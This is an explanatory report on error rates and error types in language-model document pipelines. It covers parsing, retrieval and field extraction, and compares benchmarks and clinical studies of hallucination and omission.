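# Reliability of language models in business document pipelines: errors in extraction, structuring and generation

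## How a document pipeline works and what counts as an error

Businesses keep much of their working information in documents written for people, such as annual reports, invoices, contracts, insurance claims and tax forms. A document pipeline is a series of software steps that turns these documents into something a person or another program can use directly. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, now do several of those steps.

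A document pipeline can produce an answer or a record. To get an answer, an analyst types a question such as "What were total liabilities at the end of 2025?" and gets a sentence back. A record is a set of named fields with a value in each, and it may go straight into an accounting system without anyone looking at it. Until recently, people filled in such records by hand. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge workers reading filings, claims and purchase orders and typing the values into other software. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells a product that automates this task. The accounting firm KPMG automatically extracts data from invoices, bank statements and leases for its audits, according to Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding is now generally available* (2025).

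### From a file to an answer

A PDF stores where characters sit on a page, but not which number belongs to which row. A scan stores only an image. The pipeline therefore starts with parsing, which turns the page into machine-readable text with its tables and reading order. Optical character recognition (OCR) is the part of parsing that recognizes characters in an image.

The steps after that are fairly standard. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline on the pattern common in industry, and it runs as follows. Software cuts the parsed text into chunks, pieces that it stores and searches as units. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model converts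 the question too, and retrieval picks the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector v:

similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. A second model then reranks them by comparing each chunk with the question's wording, and passes on only the best. In the final step, generation, a language model writes the answer from the chunks it received. The whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

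*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) describes a baseline system that cut a 780-page government financial report into chunks of about 2,000 characters and retrieved eight per question, so the model received only roughly 1 percent of the document each time. Some systems search by keyword instead of by vector, and some let a model run its own searches and read the text around the results, but in all of them the model answers from text that an earlier step selected.

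### From a file to a record

Making a record also starts with parsing. Next comes field extraction, which is finding the values the user wants, and then structuring, which is writing those values into a fixed form that software can use. This is usually JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. A schema lists each field's name, type and meaning. The same invoice schema has to work for invoices from every vendor, however different they look. Zhang and colleagues define the task so that any field without a value in the document must be returned as null, an explicit blank.

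Schemas vary widely in size. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of the same name, has a 12-field schema for sports results and a 369-field schema for the financial reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zhang and colleagues' schemas for the US income tax return, Form 1040, have more than 1,300 fields each.

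There is often no search step here, because the model gets the whole document. There may also be no separate parser, because a vision-language model, which takes page images as well as text, can receive the pages and the schema and return the finished record in one call. Reading, finding and writing can each still go wrong, even when there is no intermediate file to inspect.

### Two meanings of "extraction"

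Vendors and researchers use the word "extraction" for two different jobs, and Microsoft's documentation for its document service uses it for both. There, "content extraction" means parsing, or getting text, tables and layout off the page, while "field extraction" means producing values for a schema. A system can parse a page perfectly and still fill a field with a value from the wrong line.

Field extraction can involve more than copying. Microsoft's service can copy a value as it stands in the document, choose a category from a fixed list, or generate a value freely, as with a summary. A language model often does the extraction, writing out the values much as it would write an answer, so the common contrast between extraction and generation is a poor guide to which software is doing the work. In Microsoft's service, for example, specialized models handle OCR and layout, and generative AI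 handles field extraction.

Sometimes a language model also reads the document. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) sorts parsing methods into pipelines of separate components, general vision-language models, and vision-language models specialized for parsing. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes end-to-end parsers, which map a page image directly to structured text and handle character recognition, table structure and reading order in one model. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another LlamaIndex benchmark, tested 16 configurations of general vision-language models as parsers and 19 configurations of dedicated parsing products.

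The distinction between extraction and generation is about the task, and the one between pipeline and model is about how the software is built. A model can be used on either side of both distinctions, so reading errors can include invented content as well as misread characters. On one page in Doulcet and colleagues' tests, the parser Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was nowhere in the document.

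### Kinds of error

Careful annotators settle on a correct value for each question or field, the gold answer, and evaluators measure errors against it.

An omission is a value or fact that is in the document but missing from the output. A fabrication is a value or statement in the output that the document does not support. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish the two by letting each field hold a value, hold an explicit null, or be absent from the output. If the gold record has a value and the output lacks the field, they count an omission. If the gold record has null and the output has a value, they count a fabrication, which they call a hallucination. They count the two separately because a fabrication may put false information into other systems, while an omission loses true information. In a written answer, an omission is often partial. When asked what sentences two defendants had received,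 Leung and colleagues' system gave only one of them.

A wrong value is an error in which the document contains a value but the model returns a different one. The difference can be a single digit. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of field extraction from document images, shows a model returning 4.32 for a tax amount printed as 2.32. In finance, mistakes of scale are common enough that two studies of questions about SEC filings, *Fin-RATE* (2026) and *FinSAgent* (2026), categorize unit and scale errors separately from arithmetic errors.

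Both studies also have a category for values from the wrong period, and *Fin-RATE* has one for answers about the wrong company or metric. These errors are hard to spot because the figure is a real, published one and is usually of a plausible size.

Failure to abstain means answering, or filling in a field, when the evidence is missing. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the documents did not give the total liabilities of a company called Artistic Creations at the end of 2019. The model took $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added a restructuring, and reported $85 million. Leung and colleagues classify this error as reliance on the model's own background knowledge, but it is equally a fabrication and a failure to abstain. They say that their sixteen error types overlap, partly because early errors cause later ones.

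The last kind of error, invalid output, applies mainly to records. The output doesn't follow the schema's form, for example because the JSON stops halfway or a field has the wrong name. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) reports that models invented more descriptive labels, such as "Working_Capital_10k", which made the output unreadable to the receiving program. Invalid output is at least easy to notice, but output can also be valid and wrong throughout. In one of Ferguson and colleagues' five domains, 90 percent of outputs were valid, while only 12.5 percent of fields passed the content check.

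### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators usually sum up a set of extracted values with three numbers. Suppose a supplier's statement lists ten invoices, and a pipeline returns eight amounts, six of them right. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of true values that the pipeline returned, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

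The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot score well by returning only a few safe values or by returning every candidate value.

Precision and recall depend on how a benchmark counts blank fields. Zhang and colleagues count every single-valued field toward both measures, whether or not the system filled it. If the ten amounts were separate boxes on a form, with six right, two wrong and two left empty, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.60. Under these rules, precision and recall can differ only when there are repeated records, such as the rows of a list. Scores from benchmarks with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

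F1 also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. An amount a thousand times too small counts as one miss, the same as a misspelled street name. Doulcet and colleagues built their parsing benchmark partly to correct for this. They intended a single critical error, such as a changed amount, to lower an otherwise correct page's score by at least ten points out of 100.

### One figure through the whole chain

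For example, an invented manufacturer's 2025 annual report contains a balance sheet headed "in thousands". The row for total liabilities shows 4,210 in the 2025 column and 3,865 in the 2024 column beside it. The gold answer for total liabilities at the end of 2025 is therefore $4,210,000, whether a user asks for the figure or a schema has a field for it in dollars.

If all goes well, the parser transcribes the heading, the year labels and the row. Any chunking keeps them together, and any search finds them. The model takes the 2025 column, multiplies by a thousand and writes the result. Here are five ways to spoil it:

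| What goes wrong | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The heading "in thousands" disappears | Parsing | $4,210 |
| A chunk boundary separates the heading from the row | Chunking | $4,210 |
| Search returns the 2024 annual report | Retrieval | $3,865,000 |
| The model takes the adjacent column | Generation or field extraction | $3,865,000 |
| The model copies the figure into the field without scaling it | Structuring | $4,210 |

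Each of these matches or closely resembles a documented error. Doulcet and colleagues list missing header rows and dropped units among table-parsing errors. Conversion can also change the numbers themselves. Tamang and colleagues found that interest rates printed as 11.00 had become 1100 because the converter put the decimal point in the cell below. Better searching afterwards would not have restored the decimal point.

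The effect of splitting a table is easy to underestimate because a person looking at the page sees the heading and the total together. In Tamang and colleagues' report, a figure sat a median of 13 lines below the header that gave its unit. When they cut the text into plain chunks of 2,000 characters, 18 percent of the chunks with figures in them contained no unit. The units were lakh and crore, Indian terms for 100,000 and 10 million, so a wrong guess meant an error of a factor of 100. A model might decline to answer from such a chunk, which would be reasonable without the unit but still an omission for the user.

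A model can find the right line in a table but take the value from an adjacent column. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 30, 2025. The model quoted the correct line, which held four figures, but returned −2,874 instead of the adjacent 3,145. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) describes the same pattern in document images, where models recognize the values in a table but attach them to the wrong row or column header. If a parser swapped the labels for the two years, even a model that read the parsed table correctly would return the same wrong number.

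The unscaled field is the hardest of the five to notice, because 4210 is a valid number and the schema accepts it. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* reports a similar error, in which a smaller model found the right intermediate values but misplaced the decimal point when converting units, giving −1936.82 instead of −19368.16.

Nandula's counts suggest that such slips are common. He gave ten small open models three pages at a time, always including one with the answer if the question was answerable. The models produced 944 wrong answers that passed an automatic check of the page and line they quoted. Of these, 57 percent had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and 30 percent came from the right line but the wrong period or column. Larger models may do better, and the test excluded search failures, so these proportions cannot be assumed to hold for a complete pipeline.

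The five faults produce only two different wrong outputs, so the output alone rarely shows which stage failed, and people who build and test these systems disagree about where most errors begin. Some say errors begin when the page is read, because every later step inherits the parser's mistakes. Others point to splitting and search, where the right passage fails to reach the model or arrives without the heading that gives it meaning. A third group says the model has the right evidence but takes the wrong column, unit or period. A fourth view, about records in particular, is that structured extraction fails at the output, when a model has to fill a long or broad schema completely and in valid form.

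## How often these systems are wrong

Published error rates for language models that work from documents range from under 2 percent to more than 30 percent. Some systems are better than others, but much of the spread comes from how people set up the tests and count the errors.

### Answers from a text the model is given

In the simplest kind of test, a model summarizes a clean text, which rules out errors in parsing or search. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a leaderboard of this kind since 2023 and rebuilt it in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance and are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model must use only the given article and keep its summary to a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detection program scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts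 as hallucinated. The reported rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinated, regardless of how many false statements each one contains.

At the relaunch, the lowest rate was 3.3 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Among models known for strong reasoning, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6 percent. Rates were higher for long articles than for short ones, and higher for dense text, such as the reference manual for a computer chip, than for plain news writing. They were also much higher than on the old leaderboard, which used 1,000 easier articles. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and reports them separately.

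The detector is the weak point of this design. It inflates the measured hallucination rates when it flags faithful summaries and lowers them when it misses errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe Vectara's own efforts to measure hallucination and say that limitations in current detection motivated part of the work. Vectara also has a commercial interest, since it sells both the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations.

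Google's test, FACTS Grounding, is closer to what an analyst would ask for. Contractors wrote 1,719 requests, each requiring a long answer about a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks in finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or evades the request. For example, if a user asks why a company had difficulties in the third quarter, an answer that says only that it "faced challenges" fails, even though the company's report fully supports it. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, holds the unpublished part of the test and runs the models.

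In December 2025 the best score was 74.2 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so about one answer in four failed. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1 and OpenAI's o3 36.2. The contractors had instructions to avoid requests that needed mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so hard calculations don't explain these failures. Many questions about company accounts need some arithmetic, which adds another source of error.

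The current version of this test has exactly the same requests as the first, and the main change was in the judges. Scores seem to have gone down over time. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, the best model scored 83.6 percent. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that tracks results on that version, later listed a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2 percent on the current version.

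Cheng and colleagues published enough detail to work out how much the judges matter. They tried various judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The precision and recall they give for each judge imply these pass rates:

| Who graded the 320 answers | Answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The three original judges, on average | 275 | 86% |
| People | 252 | 79% |
| The two current judges, on average | 225 | 70% |

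The same answers therefore lose about 16 points when the judges change, enough to explain the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. On this sample the current judges were stricter than people, so the true failure rate of the best model may be somewhat below one in four. The judges also disagreed with people about which answers were bad. Of the 68 answers that people had failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33, and it also rejected 42 that people had passed. It agreed with people 76 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 72 percent of the time, while a judge that approved everything would have agreed 79 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues still had good reason to prefer the new pair, because a judge that approves everything finds no errors.

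Vectara's ranking of models also differs from the FACTS Grounding results reported by Cheng and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but was roughly level with second place on FACTS Grounding. A buyer could easily have chosen a model using one list and rejected it using the other.

Both sets of results are about a year old, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, an industry analyst's test updated in August 2026, gives more recent figures for one narrower error, failure to abstain. It measures whether models invent evidence for a metric that is missing from a very long document. Over 204 questions, Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, scored 100 percent, GPT-5.5 98.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4. If the questions are independent, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The score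 also gives little idea of how well a model answers when the metric is in the document.

### When the system has to find the text

Most business tools search for their evidence, which adds another source of error. The best-known figures come from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of them, meaning they got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support the answer. These figures are still cited, but they describe products from 2024 and are best treated as historical.

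Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports a more recent figure, the share of statements in hospital record summaries that an automatic detector flagged. It describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who studied a summarizing tool from the records company Epic in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built a detector that splits a summary into single factual statements and judges each one. Of the tool's 706 summaries, they used 30 to develop the detector and another five to compare it with physicians' judgments. They then ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 statements.

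The 12 percent is a share of statements, not summaries. The average summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about seven of them. If the flags had been spread randomly across the statements, only about one summary in 2,000 would have had none.

The reliability of the 12 percent figure depends on the detector, which agreed with the physicians on 96.95 percent of 295 statements and disagreed on about nine. Assuming the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9 percent if all the disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15 percent if they were all misses. Both estimates are weak because the statements came from only five summaries, and statements from the same summary tend to share the same difficulties.

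Two other results from the hospital study are relevant to any system that searches for its own evidence. First, the tool used, on average, only 5.8 percent of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a good deal, so it didn't necessarily miss 94 percent of the facts, but you can't tell from a count of false statements what it left out. Second, only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries had the same meaning. A tester who checks one output per document is therefore checking only one of several that the tool might have produced.

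Another medical study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), found a far lower rate. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes, produced under 18 experimental set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences, and the omission rate was 3.45 percent, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which reviews the work. They judged 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

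The hospital tool's error rate is eight times as high, and the difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Counting by sentence should normally give the higher rate, because a sentence often contains several statements and is counted as wrong if any of them is false. The gap more likely comes from differences in the systems and the graders. The hospital tool had to choose from a large record, while the models in the other study summarized consultations, and one study used an automatic detector while the other used clinicians. The two studies also examined different summaries, so their figures can't show how much each difference contributes.

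### Values in a record

Errors in records are naturally counted by field. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* (AWE) tests how well models extract names, dates and numbers from letters to investors. Mantle, a software company, generates the letters itself in five layouts, from bullet lists and newsletter cards to formal financial statements and a long report with an appendix. It creates each letter along with an answer key that gives the correct value of every field.

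Mantle splits the wrong answers more finely than most testers do:

- *Missing* means that the model returned null or left out an item from a list.
- *Scale* means that the number is off by a power of ten, as when a model reads a table in thousands literally.
- *Rounding* covers numbers within 5 percent of the right value but outside the permitted tolerance.
- *Sign* covers numbers with the wrong sign, such as a loss reported as a gain.
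- *Near date* covers dates within three days of the right one.
- *Wrong* covers the rest.

This split is useful because the errors need different remedies. A missing value leaves a gap that a person can fill. A scale error, like the $4,210 that should have been $4,210,000, puts a plausible number in the accounts, but a comparison with last year's figure might catch it. The same kind of comparison would miss a date that is two days off, which could matter a great deal in a contract.

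Mantle counts invented values separately, so they don't lower the accuracy score. These are values for fields that the letter doesn't state, and list entries, such as investments, that don't exist. Suppose a letter states 100 of the requested values and omits 20 more. A model gets 95 right, misses three, gets two wrong, and fills in ten of the 20 fields that should be blank. Its accuracy under Mantle's rules is 95 percent. But only 95 of the 107 values it returned are right, so its precision is 89 percent. A company that loads the record straight into a database needs both numbers.

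Reported accuracy also depends on how testers count failed documents. If a model produces nothing usable for a letter, Mantle counts all the letter's fields as missing. Excluding such letters from the average would raise the same model's reported accuracy.

### What people get wrong

A business deciding whether to automate a task also needs to know how often its staff make mistakes. Some of the best direct comparisons between staff and language models come from hospitals, where doctors routinely condense long records into summaries.

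*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared two narratives, one by a physician and one by a language model, for each of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Two reviewers from a group of 22 senior physicians assessed each narrative without knowing which kind it was. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a trade press report on the study, the reviewers found no difference in overall quality. The model's narratives had more errors, mainly omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain statements that the notes didn't support.

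Some of those unsupported statements may have been true, because a physician who has treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who has only the notes will count such statements as fabrications. The same could happen in an office, where an experienced clerk may correct a supplier's name from memory. This explanation does not apply to a language model that had only the notes.

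*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated family-practice records, also found similar numbers of errors. Reviewers identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They called only one of the AI's errors a hallucination. The AI had written that a doctor raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, when the record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose well. Because the summary reported the dose increase correctly, the made-up reason is hard to spot without checking the record.

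Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. The polished AI drafts may have led the junior doctors to read less carefully. Because fewer edits did not mean fewer errors, companies that judge a tool by how rarely staff correct it could overestimate its accuracy.

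epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports another pilot, covering 384 discharges, in which physicians used the AI's text in 57 percent of their final notes. Missing details remained the main concern. This is a measure of how useful doctors found the drafts, and it can't stand in for an error rate.

None of these studies measured clerks typing in invoices or lawyers reviewing contracts, so they can't supply a human error rate for that work, though they do show that it isn't zero. A company can measure its own rate by having two people independently enter the same sample of documents, then resolving every disagreement by checking the original document.

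### Why the rates cannot be lined up

Put side by side, the main results for written answers look like a ranking:

| Study | One case is | Who finds the text | Who grades | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A sentence | The tester | Clinicians | 1.47% |
| Vectara | A summary | The tester | A detector | 3.3% for the best model |
| Yesil Science, on the hospital preprint | A statement | The tool | A detector | 11.79% |
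| Magesh and colleagues | An answer | The tool | People | 17% to 33% |
| Cheng and colleagues | An answer | The tester | Two model judges | 25.8% for the best model |

The ranking is mostly misleading because the rates in the top and bottom rows count different things. The 25.8 percent failure rate is about 18 times the 1.47 percent rate, but the first is per response and the second is per sentence. If a note has 20 sentences, each with an independent 1.47 percent chance of a hallucination, the chance that the whole note is clean is 0.9853^20, or about 74 percent. About 26 percent of such notes would contain at least one hallucination, which is almost exactly the failure rate of the best model on FACTS Grounding. The tasks and graders differ, so this doesn't prove that the systems are equally good, but the figures alone can't show which is better.

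The testers also treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of its rate, whereas Cheng and colleagues, on Google's leaderboard, count an answer that avoids the question as a failure. A model that often refuses therefore looks better on Vectara's leaderboard than on Google's. The right treatment for a business depends on how much a refusal disrupts its work. A refusal may cause a delay of a few minutes if a person is waiting to take over, but it can hold up a payment in an automated process.

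When testers supply the text, they measure only the last step of a pipeline. A company whose search tool often returns the wrong year's report will see more errors than either leaderboard suggests. A company can also see fewer errors, because the leaderboards use long documents with a lot of irrelevant material, and a good search tool might give the model just the two paragraphs it needs.

Synthetic documents such as Mantle's have the advantage that no model can have memorized them. Public filings may well be in a model's training data, so the model could recall a figure that it failed to read. But synthetic documents contain only the difficulties that their makers thought to include. Real archives contain crooked scans, handwritten corrections, and invoices that suppliers have redesigned without notice. A high score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform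 on a company's own files, though a low score is a more serious warning.

### From fields to whole documents

Vendors and testers usually quote accuracy per field, but an invoice with one wrong amount is a wrong invoice. If each field is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n fields in a record are right is:

P(all right) = pⁿ

At 99 percent accuracy per field, a record with 50 fields has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, chance of being entirely correct, so about four records in ten contain an error. That share rises quickly as the schema grows. The other schema sizes in the table roughly match the sports, financial report and tax return schemas in the two ExtractBench benchmarks.

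| Fields in the record | 95% per field | 99% per field | 99.9% per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54.0% | 88.6% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 369 | under 0.01% | 2.5% | 69.1% |
| 1,300 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 27.2% |

A system would need 99.98 percent accuracy per field, or about one error in 5,000 fields, to get 99 percent of 50-field records entirely right. The largest schemas are probably less difficult than they look in the table, because many boxes on a tax return are blank for most people, and a system can easily get those right by leaving them blank.

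Errors in document pipelines usually cluster rather than occur independently. If a parser drops the heading "in thousands", every value in that table is wrong. If the JSON stops halfway, all the fields after that point are missing. For a given accuracy per field, clustering makes the share of entirely correct records higher than it would be if errors were independent.

At 99 percent accuracy per field, the share of records with no errors depends on how the errors are distributed. In 100 records of 50 fields each, 50 of the 5,000 fields are wrong. The number of fully correct records can range from 50, if every error falls in a different record, to 99, if all the errors fall in the same one. If errors are independent, the average is 60.5. If the fields instead form ten blocks of five, such as the rows of a table, and each block is either all right or all wrong, errors cluster in fewer records.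 When blocks fail independently with a 1 percent chance each, the share of fully correct records is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent.

Errors can also cluster because some documents are harder than others. In a hypothetical batch, nine records in ten come from clean files, where the system gets 99.9 percent of fields right, and the tenth comes from a poor scan, where it gets 90.9 percent right. The average is again 99 percent per field, but now 85.7 percent of records are perfect. The poor scans contain 91 percent of the errors. If staff can recognize those scans and enter them by hand, they can remove most of the errors by handling a tenth of the documents. If the same number of errors were scattered evenly, checking a tenth of the documents would find only about a tenth of them.

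## The view that errors begin when the page is read

Parsing comes before search and generation, and in most pipelines no later step goes back to the original page. If a parser drops a minus sign, the search tool stores a positive number and the model reports it. People who trace errors to parsing conclude that a business should improve its parser before paying for better search or a stronger model.

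*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have focused on improving search tools and answering models and paid much less attention to the text that both depend on. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Databricks, takes a similar view after testing agents, which are models that run their own searches and programs over many steps. It calls parsing quality "a critical and often underappreciated bottleneck". People can see a blurred number or an odd layout, it argues, but an agent has only the parsed text and must work without whatever parsing lost.

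Some proponents of this view sell parsing. Databricks owns the parser that did best in its own test. LlamaIndex sells document software, and several of the errors described earlier come from its parsing benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues work at universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of them also helped to build MinerU, an open-source parser that was included in their test but did not come first overall.

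### How a page gets misread

People see a table as a grid, but a parser has to infer the grid from the positions of characters and lines. It can therefore get the grid wrong even when it reads every character correctly.

Layered headings are a common cause of these errors. In one US Treasury table that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reproduce, a heading for September 30, 1990 sits above separate groups of columns for currency and coin, each with its own total. If a parser keeps only the bottom layer of headings, several columns have the same label, "Total". Markdown, a simple text format, cannot show a heading that spans several columns. The researchers instead joined the layers into one label for each column, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total".

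A table that continues on the next page can also lose its headings if they appear only on the first page and the parser handles each page separately. The remaining rows then come out as unlabeled numbers.

Units often sit outside the grid, in a line above the table or in a footnote. They also change from table to table, so even a reader who knows the publication can't supply a missing unit from memory. A Treasury table from March 1941 is in thousands of dollars, and one from March 1980 is in millions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that even their best parser sometimes lost subheadings, descriptions and footnotes, and shifted or dropped rows and columns.

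Reading order matters most on pages with several columns, such as newspapers. A parser that reads straight across the page joins halves of unrelated sentences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that could be answered only by joining two paragraphs separated by a column break, a table or a picture. Vision-language models did badly on these questions, though they were otherwise the best parsers in the test. MinerU, which orders paragraphs by fixed rules, came close to the result with perfect text.

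Parsers also misread or omit numbers, even on clean, sharp pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces the PureDocBench benchmark, gives examples. The parser GLM-OCR changed the total on a bill of lading, a carrier's receipt for cargo, from $426,370 to $420,370, although it correctly copied the same amount where it was written in words. Another parser, HunyuanOCR, omitted the $3,845 total from a medical bill's table of charges and stretched the neighboring label to fill the gap, so the row still looked complete.

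Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that such errors were frequent in parser output, which they divided into blocks of about 130 tokens. Even with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the parser that did best overall in their main test, 32 percent of plain-text blocks contained a wrong character or word. Among table blocks, 75 percent had an error in the text and 60 percent had one in the structure. Many of these errors were probably harmless, and the parsers are now old.

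### Clean files, copies and photographs

PureDocBench is more current, covering 58 parsers and models released up to September 2026. Language models wrote its 1,475 artificial pages, including invoices, medical records, contracts and shipping documents, as web page code. The code contains the exact text and table structure, so it supplies the gold answer, which people then reviewed.

Each page exists in three versions. The first is a clean image, and the second has simulated damage, such as aging, uneven lighting or photocopying marks. For the third, people photographed a printout, a photocopy or a screen, or shared a compressed screenshot through a messaging app. The content is the same in all three, so any difference in score comes from the image.

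The score out of 100 averages the accuracy of text, tables and formulas.

| Parser or model | Clean | Simulated damage | Photographed or re-shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR, a dedicated parser | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Average of all 58 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 |

TeleOCR leads on clean pages but loses 18 points on photographed ones, where Gemini 3.6 Flash is best. A company that compares parsers on clean PDFs from suppliers could therefore pick the wrong one for expense receipts that staff photograph. On average, general vision-language models lost 9.3 points on the photographed pages, compared with 14.2 for parsers built as a pipeline of stages.

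Formulas make up a third of the score, and few invoices contain any, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that one value in five is wrong. For tables alone, GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 87 across the three versions. The photographed set includes 83 images that the reviewers found very hard to read, though leaving them out hardly changed the ranking. These artificial pages have the weakness described earlier for Mantle's letters, and they include little handwriting. Still, a clean computer-generated page should be about the easiest kind to parse, and no system scored above 87.2.

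### From a misread page to a wrong answer

Parsing scores don't measure how much a misreading matters to the user. A parser may garble a footer that nobody asks about, or drop the one line that contains the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Document Parsers Break?* by deliberately damaging pages and asking the same questions before and after the damage.

The researchers used two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, and 975 questions written from the parsers' output on undamaged pages. In one condition they erased a small patch of the page. In another they put marks of almost the same total area where the layout was sensitive, such as across a line of text or at the edge of a block. A language model then answered the questions from the parser's output.

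| Damage to the page | Area affected | Exact answers with MinerU | Exact answers with PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Small patch erased | 0.10% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Small marks on the layout | 0.11% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Large area erased | 16.61% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

Erasing the patch lowered scores by half a point at most, while marks of the same size on the layout lowered them by 5.5 to 7.3 points. A thin mark through a line can make the parser skip the line and join the text above it to the text below. The result may read smoothly, with nothing to indicate to the search tool or the model that a line is missing. With MinerU, the parsed text lost the answer in 13.7 percent of cases after the layout damage, compared with 1.1 percent after the patch was erased. A keyword search had the answer among its top five chunks for 94.6 percent of questions on undamaged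 pages and for 81.0 percent after the layout damage. Someone who saw only the search results might have blamed the search tool for errors the parser had made.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which damage would do harm. They count a block of text as lost if nothing in the new output both overlaps its old position and keeps at least half of its wording:

structural loss rate = lost blocks / all blocks on the undamaged page

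Across 29 types of damage, the loss rate accounted for 73 percent of the variation in character errors with MinerU and 92 percent with PP-StructureV3. The area affected accounted for only 38 and 11 percent, respectively. Some of the agreement between loss rate and character errors is automatic, because both come from comparing the same two outputs, so the fall in correct answers is better evidence.

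The harm was concentrated in a few pages. When the researchers ranked 349 damaged pages by structural loss and restored the clean reading of the worst 35, they recovered 35 percent of the lost answers with MinerU and 65 percent with PP-StructureV3. Picking pages at random would recover about 10 percent. A business can't copy this method directly, since it rarely has an undamaged version of a bad scan to compare with.

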